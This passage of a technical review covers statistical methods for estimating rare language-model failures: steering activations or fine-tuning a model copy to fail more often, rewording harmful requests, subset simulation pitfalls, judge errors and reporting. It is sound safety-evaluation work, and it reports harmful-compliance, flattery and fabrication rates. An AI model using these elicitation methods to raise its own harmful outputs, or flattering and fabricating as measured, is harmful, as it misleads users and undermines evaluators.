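Ordinary importance sampling can use a less safe model as the proposal distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues create one by altering the tested model's activations while it generates text. This requires the model's weights, so the method doesn't work on a model that they can only query.

A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues limit this unevenness in two ways. They mix each token's altered probability with the original one, and they can return to the original model after a set number of tokens. If the original model makes up half the mixture, no token can contribute a factor above 2 to the weight. Over 100 tokens the product could still reach 2^100, about 10^30. If the sampler returns to the original model after ten tokens,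 the later factors are all 1 and the weight can't exceed 1,024. Returning early works when the opening words determine whether the model complies, but it is less useful for a failure that only develops late in an answer.

They adapt the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point. They generate answers with many random settings, then pick the setting that gives the failures the highest weighted log-probability. They choose this setting using a tenth of the prompts and apply it to all of them.

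Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight chat models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. They used a fine-tuned language model to judge which answers were harmful, and its errors matter more as the number of answers per request grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never complied.

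Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough for a probability of about 0.0001. But the direct estimates are least reliable at that level. An estimate of 0.0001 rests on a single harmful answer in 10,000, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful answer in the direct samples. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one and being included. Its direct estimate is then at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate from importance sampling would look too low.

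A second test compared importance sampling with direct sampling for estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made things up. The models answered 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer trait.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from just under one in a million to 0.19. An accurate estimate for one wording can be a poor guide to another wording with the same meaning. They also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the requests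 at random, so most in the second group had other versions in the first, and the test doesn't show how well the predictions would work for new topics.

### Training the altered model

Yang and colleagues go further and train a copy of the model to fail more often, a method they call iterative unalignment. Because the original model stays unchanged, they can still calculate the exact weight of every answer. The training needs no examples of the failure, only a search score that indicates which changes to the copy should make the failure more likely.

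If a share r of the copy's answers are failures, the squared relative error of an estimate from N answers is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how far the mix of failures from the copy differs from the original model's mix. With r = 0.5, an identical mix and 128 answers, the relative error is 9%. Now suppose that one kind of failure accounts for a tenth of p but only a thousandth of the copy's failures. χ² rises to about 9.8 and the relative error to 40%. About 94% of runs contain no failure of that kind, so they give estimates that are 10% too low on average and look as precise as before.

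Yang and colleagues therefore train the copy to increase

search score − λ × (departure from the original model),

where the second term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. If λ is too small, the copy concentrates on a few ways of failing and the estimates are far too low. If it is too large, the copy hardly ever fails. The algorithm adjusts λ during training by checking the effective sample size, and once a tenth of the answers are failures it uses only the failures for this check. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect a way of failing that the copy has never produced.

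Their main test was whether a chosen token appears anywhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. This event is harmless, but its reference probability is easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model provides the probability that the chosen token comes next. Adding these probabilities until the token first appears, or until the answer ends if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate of p. For example, if the probability is 2 × 10^−11 at each of 50 steps, the estimate is one in a billion. The same set of ordinary answers gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest tokens tested, these reference values had relative errors of about 1%. The importance sampler couldn't use this shortcut and had to work from yes-or-no labels of whether the token appeared.

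Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events of three kinds, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For single tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct Monte Carlo, including the computation for training. After training, the method needed only 128 answers from GPT-2 per estimate. The 95th-percentile error then averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. These estimates are rough, but 128 ordinary answers would almost certainly contain no failures and so give almost no information about p.

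These tests favour the method because the probability of the chosen token is an ideal search score. If the failure were an agent deleting data through several tool calls, the tester would have to find another score. In preliminary experiments, the method still worked with a search score that also favoured harmless answers, but the error grew as the score matched the failure less closely.

### Extrapolating between two models

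Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate p by extrapolation. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, interpolates between the logits of two models, measures the failure where it is more common, and extends the trend to the model under test. As with engineers' extrapolation from a weakened structure, the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the measurements. An earlier technique, Logit Diff Amplification, also combines two models' logits, but to find unwanted behaviour rather than estimate its probability.

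### Why the gains are not comparable

The published gains range from about 2 to more than 800, but they measure different things:

| Study | Models | Failure probabilities tested | Largest reported gain | What the gain counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M | 0.0000124 | 2.16 | Samples; the method needs no training |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models | Down to about 0.0001 | 10 to 20 | Samples for each estimate |
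| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Down to 0.000000001 | Over 800 on average, below 0.0000001 | Computation, including training |

Rarity alone can account for large differences in gain, because direct Monte Carlo needs about a thousand times as many answers to estimate a failure probability of one in ten million as it does for one in 10,000. A gain of 20 at one in 10,000 and a gain of 800 below one in ten million therefore don't show which method is better.

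Training the altered model takes a fixed amount of computation, which matters less the more often the tester reuses the model. Angell and colleagues choose one setting for a whole set of prompts, whereas Yang and colleagues train a separate copy for each event. Checking a method takes many repeated estimates and a precise reference, which Yang and colleagues say limited the size of the models they could test.

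The studies also measure error differently. Liu and colleagues' gain depends on the variance between runs. Yang and colleagues object that squared errors penalize overestimates much more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81, and one a hundred times too high has 9,801, while an underestimate never exceeds 1. A few extreme overestimates can therefore dominate the average, or by chance not appear in the runs at all. Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of runs stay within. This measure is steadier, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs, which may include the huge overestimates that keep an unreliable sampler correct on average. Direct Monte Carlo also has difficulty doing well on this measure, because it needs about 3/p answers per run for 95% of runs to contain a failure.

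### Tests on the same events

Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' sampler on events whose probabilities they had verified. It gave estimates for moderately rare events but found no failures when the probability was below about 0.00001. They attribute this to the sampler's small, local changes, which make isolated kinds of failure hard to reach. The tilt affects only which new endings the chain accepts, so the original model still has to write the failing text first, and it may not do so in any practical number of attempts. This is consistent with Dorman and colleagues' own results, since readability changes gradually and the chain could move towards the extremes in small steps.

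Yang and colleagues also found that a cross-entropy search, even with an informative search score, can fail on events that their gradient-based training can handle.

Liu and colleagues compared weighted ensemble sampling with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' method. On the story about the cabinet, estimates from the latter two methods varied more than those from the best weighted ensemble version. The paper doesn't give the two methods' gains over direct Monte Carlo, but the published spreads imply gains of about 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method, so both were less efficient than direct sampling at a probability of about one in 80,000. All these gains are uncertain, because one or two extreme runs can change a spread measured over 40 runs.

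The same team then estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run, five runs for each method, and 10,000 direct samples for the reference:

| Type of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble, severity score only | Weighted ensemble, internal signals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0118 | 0.0179 | 0.0177 | 0.0223 |
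| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0079 | 0.0213 | 0.0206 | 0.0319 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0057 | 0.0040 | 0.0031 |

Weighted ensemble sampling with internal signals gave the closest estimate in all three cases, but these failures are common enough to estimate by direct Monte Carlo. With 1,024 samples, direct Monte Carlo would have a standard deviation of 0.0050 for disinformation, about the same as the weighted ensemble's reported 0.0052. For hate and harassment, it would have a lower standard deviation, 0.0060 compared with 0.0076. The weighted ensemble was clearly less variable only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three, and even that comparison is rough because it relies on five runs.

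Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused their existing samples. The reference probability of failure rose from 0.0000439 to 0.000289. One weighted ensemble version gave 0.000285, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 0.000113 and Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.000121, both less than half the reference value. These two methods had mostly sampled the most toxic stories, and had sampled too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures.

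## How estimates go wrong and how to check them

Subset simulation can return an estimate a hundred times too low while its acceptance rate, level probabilities and calculated error all look normal. This happens when the severity score leads the cases away from the region that contains most of the failures. Other faults are easier to see because they produce repeated cases, tied scores, one huge weight or an estimate of zero.

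### When the score leads the wrong way

Subset simulation works well if the most severe cases at each level lead towards the main failure region. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed two-variable problems where those cases lead elsewhere, which he calls counterexamples in the 2019 journal version.

In the simplest one, x and y are independent standard normal variables, and the system fails if x exceeds 4 or y exceeds 5. The failure probability p is 0.000032, and x causes about 99% of the failures. The margin is the smaller of two numbers:

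- for x, 0.85 − 0.1x up to x = 3.5, and 4 − x beyond it;
- for y, 2.3 − y up to y = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1y beyond it.

Raising x barely reduces the margin until x passes 3.5, when the margin starts to fall quickly. Raising y reduces the margin quickly at first and slowly later. The ideal levels are therefore:

| Share of all cases past the level | A case passes if | Share of these cases that pass because of x |
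|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | x > 1.65 or y > 1.61 | 50% |
| 0.01 | x > 3.73 or y > 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.001 | x > 3.81 or y > 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | x > 3.89 or y > 3.89 | 50% |
| 0.000032 (failure) | x > 4 or y > 5 | 99% |

The error arises at the second level. Breitung used 500 cases per level, and the first restricted population contains on average only 0.5 cases with x above 3.73. Most runs therefore have none, continue along y alone, and end with an estimate of about 0.0000003, which is 110 times too low. A chain could still find the main region by chance, but x exceeds 3.8 only about once in 14,000 draws.

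Sequential importance sampling has the same weakness. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, ran it 100 times on this problem. The estimates formed two clusters, one from runs that reached the main region and one from runs that missed it. A single run is therefore of little use, although the average across runs may be acceptable.

In a harder counterexample, the margin is about 8 at the centre of the distribution, rises to about 26 two units to the left, and reaches zero about 4.3 units to the left. A case moving left becomes safer before it fails, so a sampler that keeps the most severe cases moves in other directions. Because hardly any ordinary cases lead to the nearest failures, as Kinnear and DiazDelaO point out, repeated runs are likely to give similar wrong estimates.

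Losing a failure region doesn't always bias the estimate. Breitung also tested a problem with four identical failure regions, one in each corner. Of 50 runs, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. The symmetry of this problem should keep such runs from underestimating p, although Breitung expects them to. The chance of passing the next level is the same in every corner, so the remaining regions still give the right level probabilities. The set of failures is still incomplete, which matters to a developer who wants to fix them all. Losing a region biases the estimate when that region would have made up a growing share of the cases at later levels, as x does in the first problem.

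### Replies and repairs

Breitung accepts that more cases or more runs would solve each of these problems, but objects that the user can't tell when more are needed. In a 2014 textbook, Au and Wang suggest looking for sudden bends in the curve of estimated probabilities. Breitung replies that the curve generally can't reveal the shape of the failure region, and recommends using subset simulation only when a different method can verify the result.

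The simplest repair is a better score, but choosing one requires knowing what is wrong with the current score. If the margin in the first example were the smaller of 4 − x and 5 − y, the same cases would fail, but at every level, most of the cases that got past it would do so because of x.

Rashki and colleagues describe a version of subset simulation that uses enlarged copies of the failure region as levels, instead of score thresholds. The copies shrink to the region's original size during the run. At half scale, a case passes if x exceeds 2 or y exceeds 2.5, and nearly four-fifths of the passing cases pass because of x. The main region therefore dominates from the start. Like their extrapolation method, this one can fail when there is an island of failures.

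Kinnear and DiazDelaO's method, niching importance sampling, searches for the regions one at a time. It runs a small subset simulation with a single chain and records where the chain ends. Later chains cannot enter a region that an earlier one has explored. The algorithm evaluates the point halfway between two cases and places them in separate regions if that point is less severe than both. In the first example, the failures (4, 0) and (0, 5) have margins of zero and their midpoint, (2, 2.5), has a margin of 0.25, so the algorithm places them in separate regions. It then starts Markov chains from the failures it has found, fits a mixture distribution to the results and uses that distribution for importance sampling.

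In Kinnear and DiazDelaO's tests, this method consistently avoided the false answers that existing methods gave on several problems. The midpoint test requires extra evaluations, and it can't compare two written prompts because they have no midpoint. Their earlier paper, *Branching Subset Simulation* (2022), proposed a fix for subset simulation itself. Problems with several important failure regions remain a prominent challenge, according to Kanjilal and Bect (2026).

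### Chains that barely move

Metropolis steps that are too large fill the population with copies. Suppose 100 seeds each take nine steps and the chains accept 2% of candidates. They produce about 18 new cases, so the population of 1,000 contains only about 118 different ones. The next 100 seeds will include about 12 different cases, and the 100 after that about three, so from then on the run explores only the area around those three.

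The tester can detect this by counting the different cases at each level. Tracing the final failures back to the first population also helps, because a run can have many different cases that all descend from one ancestor. The first remedy is to adjust the step size. If that isn't enough, the tester can take more steps per case or use a different kind of step. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their activation sampler, the best random-walk steps typically had about twice the loss of the best Langevin steps, even though the random walk took twice as many steps. Doubling the number of steps is also a useful test, because a large change in the estimate means the original chains were too short.

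### Ties and plateaus

A judge that grades answers from 0 to 5 produces many tied scores. Suppose one answer in ten gets at least 1, one in ten of those gets at least 2, and so on, so that the probability p of a grade of 5 is 0.00001. In the last-particle method with 1,000 cases, about 900 start with a grade of 0. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 0.999.

If every replacement must score above 0, clearing the first plateau takes 900 replacements and gives a factor of 0.999^900, or 0.41, instead of 0.1. Over five grades the estimate becomes 0.011, more than 1,000 times too high. If a replacement may also score 0, clearing the first plateau takes about 9,000 replacements and the factor falls to about 0.0001, far too low.

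Walter (2015) gives three corrections in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*. Let N be the number of cases and r the number of replaced cases with the same score.

- If replacements must score higher, the factor for that score is 1 − r/N. Here it is 1 − 900/1,000 = 0.1.
- If replacements may tie, the factor is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r). Here it is 999/9,999, again about 0.1.
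- The algorithm can also attach a random number to each case to break ties. Clearing the plateau then takes about 2,300 replacements, and the usual formula works.

All three estimates are unbiased, and they agree with the usual one when there are no ties, so a tester can use them without knowing whether the score has plateaus.

In ordinary subset simulation, tied scores can cause the algorithm to keep too many cases at a level. If 400 of the 1,000 cases score at or above the cut-off and the algorithm keeps them all but records a level probability of 0.1, the estimate will be a quarter of what it should be. Recording 0.4 corrects this. A run can also stall when the next threshold equals the current one. Raising the threshold to the next possible score lets the run continue but may leave too few seeds. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub's 2022 adaptive algorithm for networks is designed to handle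 tied scores.

In adaptive multilevel splitting, all the trajectories may tie for the lowest score, leaving none to copy. Bréhier and Lelièvre call this extinction, and their algorithm stops when it happens. Repeated thresholds and uneven passing rates are early signs of this problem. A finer score is often the best remedy. For example, a tester can average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judging model assigns to it.

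### A few dominant weights

Suppose an importance-sampling run finds 200 failures, of which 199 have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.02. That one failure contributes half of the estimate, and the effective sample size is about four. A tester can detect this problem by checking the largest weight's share of the total. Deleting or capping the large weight would make repeated estimates agree better, but it would also make them too low. A better remedy is to change the proposal distribution so that it produces similar cases more often, then draw a new sample.

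If the sampler had missed the unusual failure, the estimate would have been half as large and the effective sample size would have been perfect. Yang and colleagues explain that the unevenness of the weights is hardest to measure when coverage is worst, because the sampler rarely draws the cases with the largest weights.

The tester can also use the weighted sample to estimate the probability of a milder outcome that is common enough to measure by direct sampling. A large gap between the two estimates shows that the proposal distribution covers too little of the input space.

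### Estimates of zero

A splitting run can return zero because every case reached the last level and then fell back without failing, and an importance-sampling run can return zero because its proposal distribution never produced a failure. Neither result gives an upper limit on the failure probability p, because the rule of three applies only to direct sampling.

Runs that return zero must stay in the average. If half of the runs return zero and the tester drops them, the average of the rest will be about twice p. When zeros are frequent, the tester needs a better score or a broader proposal distribution. Until then, the tester should report that the method found no failures, along with the upper limit from any direct sampling.

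### When the judge is wrong

Suppose real failures occur once in 100,000 answers, and an automated judge catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless answers. In ten million answers, it flags 100 real failures and about 10,000 harmless answers. About 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms, and the share of all answers that it flags is 101 times the true failure probability.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate rarely helps, because the tester would have to know that rate to within one in a million to estimate p with an error of 10%. Measuring it that precisely would take about a billion hand-labelled harmless answers. Checking the flagged answers takes far less work. A person who reads 10,000 of them, chosen at random, will find about 100 real failures, which is enough to estimate the share of real failures with an error of about 10%.

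Samplers add another problem because they move towards whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge gives high scores to harmless history texts about weapons, the chains may fill the last level with those texts.

Checking flagged answers by hand can correct an estimate inflated by false flags. Suppose a run estimates the probability of a flagged answer at 0.00002, and a person confirms that 60 of 200 flagged answers from the final population are real failures. The corrected estimate is 0.00002 × 60/200 = 0.000006. The hand-check adds a relative error of about 11%, or more if many of the answers share ancestors. The tester should draw the 200 answers at random and keep any repeats. With importance sampling, the chance of drawing an answer should be proportional to its weight.

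Hand-checking can't recover failures that the judge scored as harmless, because those never reached the last level. The tester can look for them among the discarded cases, but this gives only a loose upper limit on how many were missed. With a level probability of 0.1, cases that passed the second level but not the third make up 0.9% of the distribution. If a person reads 200 independent ones and finds no failures, the upper limit on their failure rate is still 1.5% by the rule of three. That is 0.000135 of all cases, more than 20 times the corrected estimate.

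A second judge can screen the flagged answers before a person reads them. If each judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers and their errors were independent, both would flag only one harmless answer in a million. But two language models may well wrongly flag the same answers, so the tester needs to measure how often this happens.

### The order of checks

The first check is to run the method on a problem with a known answer. The normal-tail example takes seconds to run and exposes a missing density check. Zuev's sum of two normal variables is equally simple and tests a much rarer event. A harder test in *Bayesian subset simulation* has two variables and four failure boundaries, two curved and two straight. Its failure probability is 5.596 × 10^−9, known to within about 0.04%. The straight boundaries account for nearly all failures but only a little over a third of the cases past the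 first level, so the test checks whether an algorithm can keep up as each region's share of the cases changes between levels. For a language model, the appearance of a particular rare token can serve as the known case.

Next, the tester should compare the method with direct Monte Carlo on the real system, using a failure threshold low enough that failures are common. With 100,000 direct cases and a probability of 0.001, the direct estimate has an error of about 10%. If subset simulation has an error of 30%, a twofold disagreement is a strong sign of a fault. This check covers the score, the sampler and the code together. Parulekar and Liu tuned their settings in the same range, on tokens with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001.

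But agreement at common levels doesn't prove the method is accurate at rarer ones. In Breitung's first example, a run that has lost the main region gives about 0.00093 at the level where the true probability is 0.001. It passes the check easily, although its final estimate is too low by a factor of 110.

Independent repeated runs can catch that fault. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding the main region, the chance that all ten runs miss it is less than 2%. The tester should plot the estimates on a logarithmic scale, because a standard deviation alone doesn't show whether they form two clusters. Breitung found that even on an easier problem, 500 estimates were far from normally distributed, though their logarithms were close to normal. A confidence interval calculated on the logarithmic scale is therefore more realistic.

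Repeated runs with the same score can all miss the same region, so the fourth check is to change the score and the starting points. For adaptive multilevel splitting, which is unbiased with any valid score, Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest running it many times with each of two scores and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. Blandfort's dissertation describes a related check for structures, in which the engineer alters the shape of the failure boundary.

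The tester can start chains from failures found by red teaming and see whether they reach the same region as the original run. If the chains stay somewhere the original run never visited, that run missed a region. The tester can't simply add these failures to the population, because they didn't come from the reference distribution and would distort the estimate.

The last check is to run a second method with different weaknesses. Sequential importance sampling is a poor check on subset simulation in Breitung's example because it fails there too. Engineers can instead run an optimizer from several starting points to find the failures nearest the centre of the distribution. In Breitung's example, it would find x = 4 and y = 5, and adding the two tail probabilities gives the right answer.

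For a language model with a fixed prompt, a search for failing answers can provide a firm lower limit on p. The model gives the exact probability of each answer, and the total for all the different failing answers found, by any method, can't exceed p. An estimate below this total is therefore too low. The limit is most useful for short answers, because each long answer has a tiny probability.

### Scoring methods against known answers

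Squared relative error is a poor way to combine errors from many events when comparing estimators. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared relative error of exactly 1. For an event with probability p, this is lower than direct Monte Carlo's average error whenever the number of cases is less than about 1/p.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss with an adjustable balance between overestimates and underestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

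p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

A larger α makes underestimates more costly, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. If ε is small enough to ignore, the losses are:

| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |

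With α = 1.5 and Parulekar and Liu's value of ε, the loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 when p is one in a billion and about 3,400 when p is one in 100,000. The loss Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero.

The ranking of the two best methods in Parulekar and Liu's tests depended on α. GA-AMLS generally did better with α = 1.5, and QLD, which mostly overestimates, did better with α = 2. They suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for product oversight, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where false alarms are more acceptable.

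A tester can also get some of this advantage by raising every estimate. If a method is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, its average loss with α = 2 is 4.05. Multiplying all its estimates by five reduces the loss to 1.6 but adds no information about the model. A ranking under an uneven loss therefore reflects both accuracy and caution, so the unadjusted estimates should be available too.

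Yang and colleagues evaluate methods by a 95th-percentile error based on |log₁₀(p̂/p)|. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite 95th-percentile error. In Breitung's example, runs that miss the main region have an error of about 2. If 40% of runs miss it, the 95th-percentile error is at least about 2, even if the average estimate is close to p. But a method that is accurate in 96% of runs and 1,000 times too high in the rest would have a low 95th-percentile error, even though its average estimate would be about 40 times too high.

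### What to report

A failure probability means little without the choices behind it. Eshra and colleagues' prompt distribution, for example, depends on the surrogate model, the prompt length, the number of random inputs and a set of random rotations, so another team would need all of them to repeat the test. A report on a hypothetical chat model might give the following details:

| Item | Example |
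|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 40-token prompts from a published generator, with its random seed; greedy decoding; no tools |
| Severity score | The judging model's probability that the answer is harmful, with the model's version and instructions |
| Failure threshold | 0.9, chosen before the first run |
| Judge's errors | 62 of 200 flagged answers confirmed by hand; no failures in 500 answers just below the threshold |
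| Evaluations | Ten runs of 5,500 answers each, plus 20,000 answers for tuning |
| Estimate | 0.000004 for flagged answers; 0.0000012 after the hand-check |
| Spread between runs | 0.0000015 to 0.0000085 before the hand-check; no zeros |
| Validated range | Agreed with direct Monte Carlo down to 0.0005 |

The evaluation count should include tuning, training and failed runs so that the comparison with direct Monte Carlo is fair. In this example, the estimate for flagged answers is more than 100 times smaller than the lowest probability in the validated range. The report should include this limitation beside the estimate and list any known-answer tests that reached rarer events.
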